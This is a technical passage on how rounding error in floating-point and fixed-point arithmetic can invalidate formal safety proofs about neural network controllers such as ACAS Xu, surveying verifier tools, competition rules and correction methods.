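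Networks built for these attacks depend on an exact cancellation between two large numbers. In double precision, the switch designed by Zombori and colleagues requires weights above $2^{53}$ (about $9 \times 10^{15}$), which an inspector would notice at once. They showed that an attacker can hide such a weight by replacing it with a product of smaller weights spread over extra layers. These weights average about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50. The disguised networks still misled MIPVerify with all three solvers, in 92 to 99% of cases for the smallest $\omega$ tested and in every case for larger values.

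Networks trained in the ordinary way don't rely on such cancellations. When Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of the original digit classifier by up to one part in ten thousand, its accuracy stayed at 98.11%. Changes of just one part in a billion stopped the hidden switch from working in about half of the altered networks. In the other half, the switch still worked, but MIPVerify could usually detect it.

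In the constructed networks, rounding changes an internal value from 1 to 0, and the designer can amplify that change as much as necessary. In a trained network of moderate size running in single precision, rounding typically changes the scores by a few millionths or less, so it can alter the choice only where the scores nearly tie. The hidden switches therefore matter mainly when someone has to certify a network from an untrusted supplier. The proofs that Jia and Rinard refuted, and the counterexamples that Murray found, are more relevant to a controller whose designers are not trying to deceive the verifier.

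Low-precision hardware weakens this distinction. In half precision, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so a network's sums can be off by 1 or more even when none of its weights look suspicious.

### Changes from run to run

A proof about one order of operations would still not cover a network whose order varies. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of this variation besides the parallel additions described earlier. Some software automatically chooses a convolution algorithm based on the workload, and may switch between Winograd and ordinary matrix multiplication. It may also merge layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format from which most verifiers read a network, does not record the order of operations, so the file does not fully determine what the deployed network will compute.

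A controller can therefore take different actions from the same state on different occasions. An engineer who replays a recorded encounter may not see the action that the aircraft took. Testing the deployed network in the states where a proof is weakest also gives no assurance about later runs, unless the software always performs operations in the same order. That makes the behaviour repeatable, but a proof that assumes real arithmetic may still not hold for it.

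Cordeiro and colleagues also mention much larger differences between platforms, such as a 2.9% change in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run. That figure includes the effect of retraining, so it is a poor measure of how much a finished network varies.

### Tolerances in verification competitions

Rounding can also invalidate a reported violation. An input that violates a property in real arithmetic may satisfy it on the computer that checks the result. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, face this problem whenever one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample. They decide which result is correct by running the network on the reported input. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one.

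Tools are supposed to report an output with each input, but some of these outputs were missing or differed from those of the reference software, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers therefore ignored the reported outputs and recomputed every output from the input. Before 2026, they also allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the required conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance.

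A tolerance on the property itself changes which inputs violate it. Suppose a property requires a score to stay below 1, and the highest possible score is 0.99995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input that produces 0.99995 counts as a violation. A tool that reports a proof and a tool that reports a counterexample could then both be right.

Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers compute the output with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property without tolerance, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

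These rules treat borderline counterexamples fairly, but they test proofs only indirectly. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds an input on which the reference software violates the property. A network that violates the property only on some other computer would pass. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded and that any check of this kind depends on the implementation.

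The 2026 results list eight tools with incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, from one case each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These figures don't measure rounding error on its own, because they don't separate it from programming mistakes or missing counterexamples.

### Discarding a possible action in a control loop

If a false proof about one network call makes the analysis discard an action that the deployed controller can take, the analysis also discards every trajectory that follows from that action. The number of missing trajectories can grow at each step, as the number of spurious branches does. With five actions and 20 control steps, a mistake in the first step can leave up to $5^{19}$ sequences unexamined, or about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$. More accurate analysis of the later steps can't restore them, because the computed set no longer contains the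 states from which they start.

The earlier example with two orders of addition shows how this could happen. Suppose the scores of the weak left turn and the strong right turn differ by $4 \times 10^{-7}$ throughout a set of states. An exact verifier correctly proves that the strong right turn has the lower score in all of them, and removes the weak left turn. The aircraft's computer adds the terms in the other order and chooses the weak left turn. Ten seconds later, the aircraft is more than 500 feet from where the analysis places it.

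With a continuous command, the same rounding error would have a much smaller effect. If each control step adds an error of $10^{-6}$ and the loop expands distances by a factor of 1.2 per step, the error grows to about 0.0002 after 20 steps. The surplus in the computed set will usually cover an error of that size but is unlikely to cover one of 500 feet.

Many flips are less serious than this example, even with discrete actions. If the reachable set crosses an action boundary, the analysis already includes both actions. A state whose action flips because of rounding then follows almost the same path as a neighbouring state that the analysis included, at least until the next near-tie. A flip is serious if the reachable set comes within rounding distance of the boundary without crossing it, or if two scores nearly tie over a whole region without changing order, because the analysis may then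 contain no trajectory similar to the one the flip produces.

Loose bounds make a wrong elimination less likely, as they did for CROWN. When each score has its own interval and two scores nearly tie somewhere in the set, the analysis can rule out one of the two actions in favour of the other only if both bounds are almost exact at that state. The box-based analysis of ACAS Xu by Clavière and colleagues therefore probably keeps both actions in most states where rounding could swap them, although its proof does not establish this. Exact star sets have no such margin, because they divide the states exactly where the two scores are equal in real arithmetic.

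The experiments by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues show that deployed networks can violate properties proved about their choices, and a controller that selects by score makes the same kind of choice. But none of the experiments includes a plant. An image attacker can set every pixel to within $10^{-7}$, whereas an aircraft reaches a near-tie between scores only if its motion happens to take it there. Even then, a changed choice leads to a collision only if the controller fails to correct it in later steps. The experiments therefore don't show how often, if ever, rounding would cause a collision in a control loop that had been proved safe.

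## Including rounding in the proof

A proof covers the deployed network if the analysis bounds the rounding error and adds it to the computed set. Most current tools skip this step. Murray writes that α,β-CROWN, CORA, NNV and several others assume real arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. Some remedies account for rounding only in the verifier's arithmetic, while others also account for it in the network's.

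### Outward rounding

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own errors. After every operation on intervals, the verifier rounds the lower end down to a representable number and the upper end up. With three significant digits, for instance, the product $1.23 \times 4.56 = 5.6088$ becomes the interval $[5.60, 5.61]$. The next operation starts from this interval, so the final interval contains the exact result.

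PyRAT includes rounding in the proof when it runs in sound mode, which works only on CPUs and which users can switch off to save time. Lemesle and colleagues claim soundness only for the network as computed in real arithmetic.

The intervals also contain the deployed network's outputs if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations. When the network adds two numbers that lie in their intervals, the exact sum lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's rounded sum lies between the first of these sums rounded down and the second rounded up. The same argument works for the other operations.

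A verifier can remove the condition on the order by widening each neuron's interval further. Let a neuron have $n$ inputs with computed values of size at most $Z_j$, weights $w_j$ and constant term $b$. The dot-product bound then limits the new rounding error to

$$\gamma_{n+1}\Big(\sum_j |w_j| Z_j + |b|\Big),$$

whatever the order of addition. With 50 inputs and 21 for the expression in brackets, the bound is $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ in single precision. It doesn't cover methods such as the Winograd algorithm, which calculate different products.

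As this error passes through the later layers, plain interval arithmetic multiplies its bound by the sum of the absolute weights at each layer. If that sum is 10 in each of six layers, the bound grows from $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to 64, which makes it useless. A zonotope can instead store the error as a new noise symbol. Later layers multiply this symbol by positive and negative weights, so much of the error may cancel.

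### Adding a deviation bound to the margin

Murray bounds the total effect of rounding on a classifier's outputs and compares this bound with the margin, the amount by which the chosen class's output exceeds a competitor's. In real arithmetic, the margin changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. A certifier can therefore guarantee the same class for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ if the margin $m(x)$ exceeds $L\varepsilon$. With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the margin must exceed 0.6.

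Rounding can affect both the margin that the certifier observes at $x$ and the margin at a nearby input $x'$. Let $\hat{m}$ be the deployed network's margin, $E_0$ a bound on its rounding error at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ a bound for all inputs within $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{m}(x') &\ge m(x') - E_\varepsilon \\
&\ge m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon \\
&\ge \hat{m}(x) - E_0 - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon.
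\end{aligned}$$

The corrected check is therefore $\hat{m}(x) > L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon$. A larger $L$ cannot replace the two error terms, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are extremely close together.

To calculate the error terms, Murray uses the layer-by-layer recursion $D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$. The new error $\beta_\ell$ depends on the size of the numbers entering the layer, so the method also tracks a bound $r_\ell$ on the length of each layer's output vector:

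$$r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon, \qquad r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\, r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|.$$

Here $\|W_\ell\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a layer with $n$ inputs, the new error is approximately

$$\beta_\ell \approx (n+1)\,u\, \big\||W_\ell|\big\|\, r_{\ell-1} + u\,\|b_\ell\|,$$

where $|W_\ell|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. These formulas fail if a number becomes too large for the format, so the method first checks that no such overflow can occur in the layer.

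### Where the real-arithmetic check fails

Murray's counterexamples to the formally verified certifier came from a search near the boundary between two classes. The search used a known attack to push an image across the boundary, then repeatedly halved the path back towards the original image. It stopped after finding 30 pairs of inputs for each of three networks. The certified distances at which the proofs failed depended strongly on the number format:

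| Format | Certified distances with counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Half precision | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Single precision | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Double precision | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

Murray then altered a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. He added a million to the constant term of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, numbers just below a million are a sixteenth apart, so the small values that distinguish the digits lose most of their accuracy. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%.

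The real-arithmetic certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual distance of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that the deployed network classified differently. Similar alterations produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a photograph classifier (7.9% of its certificates). There may be more, because the search was not exhaustive.

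The corrected check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. At the usual distances, it certified no images for the altered networks, because their error bounds were too large.

### The cost of the corrected check

For ordinary networks, the corrected check usually certifies slightly fewer inputs. The table gives the percentage certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran the networks in double precision and used the measured errors and activation sizes to tighten the bounds.

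| Test data | Real arithmetic | With rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

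Rounding error grows with the size of the input vector, while the term $L\varepsilon$ grows with the certified distance. The input bound $r_0$ is about 207 times the certified distance for photographs and 35 times for characters. Network size does not explain the large loss for photographs, since the 62-class character classifier has the same architecture and lost only about one percentage point.

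In double precision, the corrected check certified the same number of inputs as the real-arithmetic one, but in half precision it certified none. Each input to the photograph classifier has 3,072 values, so $nu = 1.5$ in half precision, and the possible rounding error in a sum exceeds the combined size of its terms.

Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that is sound for floating-point networks of this size. ERAN's graphics-card version, GPUPoly, uses DeepPoly's relaxation. GPUPoly's single-precision mode certified almost nothing for four of the five networks tested, so Murray built a more lenient version that undercounts the rounding error. The table shows the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and each method certified. Murray's figures with rounding include the double-precision measurements.

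| Test data | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, with rounding | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, with rounding (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Photographs | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

ERAN adds a rounding allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through wide and deep networks. Murray's method instead adds one error term to the final margin. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the lenient version of ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

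All the networks in the comparison were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which probably favours Murray's method. However, ERAN had an easier task, because it certified a smaller set of changes to each image. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

The result could differ for a controller such as ACAS Xu. Its five inputs are scaled to between −1 and 1, so the input vector has a length of at most $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, which helps keep rounding error small. But these networks were trained to reproduce a table of scores, so their layers may stretch vectors much more than the layers in Murray's tests do.

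### Checking the network's code

Software verifiers do not need a separate bound on rounding error because they analyse the program that computes the network. They model each number bit by bit, using the number format and order of operations specified in the code. An engineer adds an assertion, such as "for these inputs, the weak left turn has a higher score than the strong right turn", and the verifier searches for an input that violates it. The resulting proof covers the deployed controller if the compiler and the hardware preserve the behaviour of the code.

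Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers in advance because they had either built the programs to be safe or unsafe or tested every possible input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3% and none for the other 86%, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

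The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical functions, but supplying code for these functions helped little. The amount of arithmetic is itself a problem. Manino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for arrays larger than $10 \times 10 \times 10$.

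An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, far fewer than the largest network in the benchmark, but it computes seven weighted sums in sequence, which is too many for these tools to check reliably. The tools may be more useful for small parts of the controller, such as the code that scales the inputs or compares the five scores.

### Safe bounds from an optimisation solver

Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding. A solver that computes in exact fractions makes no rounding errors of its own, but it is slow, and its proofs still apply only to the network in real arithmetic. Subtracting a fixed tolerance from the solver's answer is faster but unsafe, because a network with very large weights can produce errors larger than the tolerance.

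A more reliable method is to treat the floating-point solver's answer as a suggestion and recompute the bound. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, it has to find the minimum of a linear expression $c \cdot x$ over a box $X$, subject to the inequalities $Ax \le b$. For any non-negative multipliers $\lambda$,

$$c \cdot x \;\ge\; c \cdot x + \lambda \cdot (Ax - b) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in X}\,(c + A^{\mathsf{T}}\lambda)\cdot x \;-\; \lambda \cdot b.$$

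The last minimum is easy to compute because each coordinate of the box contributes separately. The verifier takes $\lambda$ from the solver and evaluates the final expression with outward rounding. Errors in $\lambda$ loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid.

Suppose the task is to minimise $2x$ for $x$ in $[0, 1]$, subject to $x \ge 0.5$. The true minimum is 1, and the best multiplier is 2. If the solver returns 1.999 instead, the expression becomes

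$$2x + 1.999(0.5 - x) = 0.9995 + 0.001x,$$

which is at least 0.9995. The verifier loses a little accuracy, but the bound is still correct. It then repeats this calculation for every on/off pattern that the solver wants to rule out.

To cover the deployed network, the encoding also needs a variable for each neuron's rounding error:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot z + b_i + \delta_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \Delta_i,$$

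where $\Delta_i$ comes from the dot-product bound. The solver then looks for the worst combination of inputs and rounding errors. This can cause false alarms, because it treats the errors as independent even though the actual arithmetic may never produce that combination.

Murray describes FMIPVerify, a tool that is sound for floating-point networks and combines mixed-integer programming with intervals that enclose the rounded values. Its published tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. ACAS Xu networks are probably about the same size as those in the tests, but the tool may still not handle the larger sets of inputs that arise in a control loop.

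### Controllers with fixed-point arithmetic

Many embedded controllers use fixed-point numbers, which are multiples of a fixed power of two. With six bits after the binary point, for example, every number is a multiple of 1/64. These numbers are evenly spaced, so the absolute error of a single rounding has a fixed limit. Adding numbers with the same spacing is exact unless the result overflows, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Multiplication and conversion between formats still require rounding.

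Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example in which this rounding breaks a safety property. The network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2),$$

and its output must be at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, they report an output of 2.6867, which violates the property.

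Rounding both inputs down to a multiple of 1/64 gives 0.734375 and 0.484375, which produce an output of 2.6875, almost the published value. Rounding them to the nearest multiple gives 0.75 and 0.5, and the resulting output of 2.75 satisfies the property. A proof therefore has to specify the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

Sena and colleagues first simplify the network's code, for instance by computing ranges for its variables and replacing curved activation functions with lookup tables. They then translate the code into logical formulas and check them with a solver. They report verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. Later results from Manino and colleagues suggest that software verifiers do not generally perform this well on floating-point networks.

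### Fixed-point error in a whole control loop

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024), a master's thesis at the Indian Statistical Institute, includes fixed-point error in every control step. It introduces Nexus, a tool that works in two phases.

In the first phase, the user chooses the largest permitted error $\epsilon$ in the controller's command. The reachability tool POLAR-Express represents the command as a Taylor model, $p + [a, b]$. At every control step, Nexus widens the interval to $[a - \epsilon,\, b + \epsilon]$ before POLAR-Express computes the plant's motion. If the system is safe with these wider commands, Nexus records the range of every state variable.

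In the second phase, a tool called Aster chooses the number of bits for each variable and constant in the network. It looks for the fixed-point version that uses the fewest resources while its output stays within $\epsilon$ of the real-arithmetic network for all states in the recorded ranges. If no version with up to 32 bits is accurate enough, Aster reports that the problem has no solution.

The recorded ranges are valid for the fixed-point controller because the first phase allowed for its error. The initial state lies within the ranges, so the first command is accurate to within $\epsilon$, which keeps the next state within the ranges too. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

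In one test, all four state variables of an inverted pendulum on a cart must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second, or 20 control steps, with a command error of up to $10^{-5}$. Nexus proved the property and generated a controller in about three seconds. The input file printed in the thesis mistakenly checks the upper limit of the third variable twice and omits that of the fourth, although the computed range of the fourth satisfies it anyway. The file and the text also give opposite signs for the effect of the command on the pendulum, so it is unclear which plant the proof covers.

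Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report the same experiments on 12 controllers:

| Permitted command error | Proved safe | Fixed-point code generated |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 7 | 5 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 8 | 7 |

The mountain car accounts for the difference in the number of proofs. With the larger error, its computed set grew beyond the safe range during the 95 control steps. Aster also found more working code with the smaller error, even though it is a stricter requirement, but the two searches are not directly comparable because the researchers started Aster with 20 fractional bits for the larger error and 32 for the smaller one. For an adaptive cruise controller with seven hidden layers, Aster found no suitable code at either error level.

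These proofs cover a fixed number of control steps. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) studies the harder problem of proving safety under finite precision for a system's entire operation.

### Rounding bounds with discrete actions

The controllers in the Nexus experiments issue continuous commands, so the rounding error adds to the error $d$ of each step in the recursion for error growth. With discrete actions, the analysis has to include the rounding error before it eliminates any actions, because widening the command by $\epsilon$ is not enough.

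Suppose $e$ bounds the error of every computed score over a set of states, including the effect of rounding in the network's inputs. Each control step then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute sound bounds $l_{ij} \le y_i - y_j \le u_{ij}$ on the score differences in real arithmetic, using outward rounding or exact fractions.
2. Widen each range to $[l_{ij} - 2e,\; u_{ij} + 2e]$. It now contains the difference between the two scores that the deployed network computes.
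3. Remove action $i$ only if some competitor $j$ satisfies $l_{ij} > 2e$. The controller picks the lowest score, so it cannot choose action $i$ anywhere in the set.
4. Compute the plant's motion under every remaining action with a method that bounds both the integration error and the rounding error.

In the earlier example with two orders of addition, the scores of the weak left turn and the strong right turn differ by $4 \times 10^{-7}$, and $2e$ is $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Widening the difference by $2e$ on each side gives a range from $-7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$. This range contains zero, so the analysis keeps both turns and avoids the false proof.

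Star sets need the same correction when they split at an action boundary. The inequality for choosing action $i$ over action $j$ becomes

$$(v_i - v_j) \cdot \alpha \le c_j - c_i + 2e.$$

The pieces for the two actions then overlap in a thin band around the boundary. The analysis follows both actions from the states in this band.

An analyst who bounds the error of the score difference directly, as Murray does, can use an allowance smaller than $2e$, because errors from shared hidden neurons partly cancel.

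### Guaranteed integration of the plant

The proof must also account for rounding when solving the plant's equations. A small example shows how the validated simulation described earlier, also called guaranteed integration, obtains its two boxes for each time step.

Take the equation $\dot{x} = -x$, with $x$ initially between 1 and 1.1, and a time step of 0.1. As a first guess, suppose that $x$ stays in $[0.8, 1.2]$. Its rate of change then lies in $[-1.2, -0.8]$, so during the step $x$ stays in

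$$[1, 1.1] + [0, 0.1] \times [-1.2, -0.8] = [0.88, 1.1].$$

This interval lies inside the guess, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solutions stay within it. If the interval did not lie inside the guess, the method would repeat the check with a larger guess or a shorter time step.

The second derivative of the solution is $x$ itself, which also lies in $[0.88, 1.1]$. Taylor's formula therefore bounds the state at the end of the step by

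$$0.9 \times [1, 1.1] + \tfrac{0.1^2}{2} \times [0.88, 1.1] = [0.9044, 0.9955].$$

The exact range is about $[0.9048, 0.9953]$. If the computer stores only three decimals, outward rounding gives $[0.904, 0.996]$, which still contains every true state.

Aircraft models also need sines and cosines, and many mathematical libraries do not guarantee that the last digit is correct. An analysis must also enclose the library's error or use a library with proven accuracy. CORE-MATH, which Manino and colleagues describe, returns correctly rounded results and uses formally verified algorithms. However, it has no square root function, and its sine and cosine use 128-bit numbers, which most software verifiers cannot handle.

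### More surviving actions and more false alarms

With a rounding bound, the analysis keeps more actions. The controller could choose some of these extra actions on another processor or with another order of addition. Others are spurious, because $e$ is a worst-case bound that the actual errors rarely approach. Each spurious action adds a branch that may cause a false alarm.

Including rounding can add very little extra work in single precision. In the earlier illustration, both actions remain possible only in a band 0.2 feet wide. If the analysis divides the distance into cells 80 feet long, the band raises the expected number of undecided cells by about 0.25%.

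In half precision, the unit roundoff is 8,192 times larger. If all the errors grew in the same proportion, the band would be about 1,640 feet wide, and more than 20 times as many cells would be undecided. Finer cells would help little, because the undecided share is roughly proportional to $w + b$, where $w$ is the cell width and $b$ is the band width, so it no longer approaches zero as the cells shrink.

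Including rounding can also make the proof much harder if two scores nearly tie over a large region. The analysis may then keep both actions for many control steps and find paths on which the aircraft keeps reversing its turn, as happened with sensor error in HorizontalCAS.

Running the controller in double precision would reduce rounding error by a factor of about 500 million and make the band much narrower. An ACAS Xu network needs only about 13,000 multiplications per decision and makes one decision per second, so the extra computation should be small even on modest hardware. Double precision would not narrow the bands caused by sensor error or by loose bounds on the real-arithmetic network.

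## Restricting the controller so that its actions can be enumerated

An engineer can change the controller so that its network only ever receives a finite number of inputs. The analyst then runs the deployed network once on each input and records the action it selects, so the analysis uses the network's exact actions instead of bounds on what it might do over a set of states. The method suits controllers with few input variables, such as ACAS Xu.

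### Input quantization

Jia and Rinard describe the idea in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. A step in front of the network rounds every input to the nearest value on a grid. If the grid has spacing $s$ and offset $b$, the network receives

$$q(x) = b + s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x - b}{s}\right)$$

instead of $x$. With angles spaced 9 degrees apart, for example, it receives 45 degrees for every angle between 40.5 and 49.5. The weights and the arithmetic inside the network stay as they were.

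Every state in a grid cell gives the network the same input, so running the network once gives the exact output for the whole cell, without any relaxation. Because this output comes from running the network, it also includes the effects of any rounding inside it.

This second advantage depends on running the network exactly as the aircraft does. Jia and Rinard recommend executing the target implementation or an accurate simulation of it, and limit the method to deterministic programs. Their experiments processed the grid points in large batches, but an aircraft would process one state at a time, and a library may add numbers in a different order for a single input than for a batch. An analyst should therefore record the actions with the aircraft's settings, or check that every action margin exceeds the rounding bound.

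### Enumerating an ACAS Xu grid

The natural grid for ACAS Xu is the set of points in the table from which the networks learned. Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original table, for regulatory reasons, so they adapted the open-source HorizontalCAS code to produce tables with all five inputs. Each network's grid has 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft:

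$$32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672 \text{ points}.$$

They trained two networks for the case in which the previous advisory was a weak right turn and the aircraft lose vertical separation in five seconds. They then timed the check of one property from the Reluplex study, concerning the advisory for a nearby intruder. (The paper defines the property with a strong left turn but describes checking for a weak right one. This should hardly affect the time.)

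| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 neurons | 7 of 100 neurons |
| Same action as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Enumeration, 60 points for that property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal ran on several processor cores and the enumeration on one. ReluVal took 275 times as long for the large network as for the small one, while the full enumeration took little more than twice as long. A full enumeration also lets the analyst check any other property of a single network call by looking up the recorded outputs.

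An analyst who checks only part of the grid must include every point to which a state in the region can round, even points outside the region. The 60 points appear to leave some out. The property covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the count of 60 seems to include only the two grid angles in that range. States between −0.4 and about −0.393 round to a third grid angle, −0.471.

Adding the rounding step slowed the network by about 2%. It did not change how well the network agrees with the table, because the grid contains every point of the table. Between grid points, the controller's angles can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees and its speeds by up to 25 feet per second. Jia and Rinard did not measure how these errors affect the flight. They rely on earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which looking up the nearest entry of the original table gave effective advice.

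The number of grid points is the product of the number of values each input can take. Adding a sixth input with 41 values would raise the total to 35 million, which is still manageable. An image with 784 pixels would have about $10^{236}$ grid points even if each pixel could only be black or white.

### Working backwards from a collision

Enumeration describes only single decisions, so Bak and Tran combine it with the aircraft's motion to analyse the whole control loop. They round the state rather than the network's inputs. Each cell covers a range of relative $x$ and $y$ positions, ownship headings, and speeds for both aircraft. The controller converts one representative state from the cell into distances and angles, then runs the network on them.

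While the ownship holds a turn, the positions and velocities of both aircraft follow linear equations, so multiplying by a single matrix moves a polytope of states back by exactly one second. Cells with straight edges then cut it into smaller polytopes. Cells defined by distance and angle would not, because they would have curved edges.

The search starts from all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. Only relative motion matters, so Bak and Tran assume that at this moment the intruder is at the origin and flying east. With a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collision states divide into

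$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

parts. The factors are the positions, ownship speeds, intruder speeds, headings, previous advisories, and whether the aircraft share an altitude or are approaching the same one. For each part the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the set $P$ of states that lead into the part after one second under the action in force.
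2. It considers each of the five advisories that could have preceded this action, since the earlier advisory determines which network ran.
3. For each of them, it lists the cells that overlap $P$ and runs that network once per cell. It keeps a cell if the network selects the action in force, because otherwise the aircraft would have moved differently.
4. If a kept cell lies wholly outside the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, the algorithm has found a path from a permitted initial state to a collision.
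5. If all the cells gave the required action, it repeats the procedure from the whole of $P$. If the actions differed, it splits $P$ along the cell edges and continues from the kept pieces only.

The part is safe if the search runs out of predecessors without reaching an initial state.

For example, suppose a vehicle moves 3 metres towards a wall or 3 metres away from it in each control step, and must never come within 2 metres of it. The unsafe range is then $[0, 2)$, which the vehicle can enter only by advancing from $[3, 5)$. If cells are 2 metres wide, this set overlaps the cells $[2, 4)$ and $[4, 6)$. If the network outputs "retreat" in the first cell and "advance" in the second, the algorithm drops $[3, 4)$ and keeps $[4, 5)$. The vehicle could have advanced to $[4, 5)$ from $[7, 8)$, or retreated to it from $[1, 2)$, where it was already too close. If the network outputs "retreat"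 in the cell $[6, 8)$, no path from further away leads to the unsafe range.

Splitting only when the actions differ keeps the number of pieces down. In Bak and Tran's illustration, $P$ overlaps nine cells, and eight give the required action. The algorithm splits $P$ into eight pieces, although three would be enough to leave out the ninth cell. If all nine cells gave the same action, the algorithm would not split $P$.

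The backward search adds far less error than the forward analyses of ACAS Xu, which pair actions with whole boxes or enlarge sets to whole cells. It still slightly over-approximates the starting sets. The velocities allowed by a range of speeds and headings form a piece of a ring, which Bak and Tran enclose in a five-sided polygon. For a heading range of 1.5 degrees, the polygon includes speeds at most 0.1 feet per second above the limit of 1,200.

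### What the two theorems assume

The soundness theorem states that the quantized system is safe if the search finds no path from any part of the collision set. The proof traces a hypothetical collision backwards from its final state, which lies in one of the parts. The state one second earlier lies in $P$, and that state's cell must give the action that the aircraft flew, so the algorithm keeps the state. The same argument applies at every earlier second back to the initial state, which the algorithm would have reported.

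The theorem assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the ownship flies at constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once, and that the sensors are perfect. It covers only collisions at whole seconds. A backward search could in principle continue forever without reaching an initial state, but Bak and Tran never observed this.

If the search finds a path, they replay it with the original controller, which does not round the state. If the aircraft then avoids the collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. Their second theorem states that this refinement ends either with a proof for a quantized system or with a collision in the original one.

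The main argument assumes that the original system is robustly unsafe, meaning that all states in some small ball of initial states receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the ball has become an ellipsoid with nonzero volume when it reaches the collision set. If the grid is fine enough, one part of the collision set lies entirely inside this ellipsoid, and the path traced backward from that part leads into the ball.

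If no such ball exists, the argument relies on the finite precision of computer numbers. Refinement must stop when the cells are as small as the gaps between representable states, but no computer could complete such a search over the full state space. Bak and Tran call the theorem a completeness result, although it does not guarantee a proof for every safe controller.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

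Bak and Tran set out to prove that the system was safe across its full operating range. With the coarse grid, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original controller also collided in replays. The table lists the four encounters for which they published complete traces.

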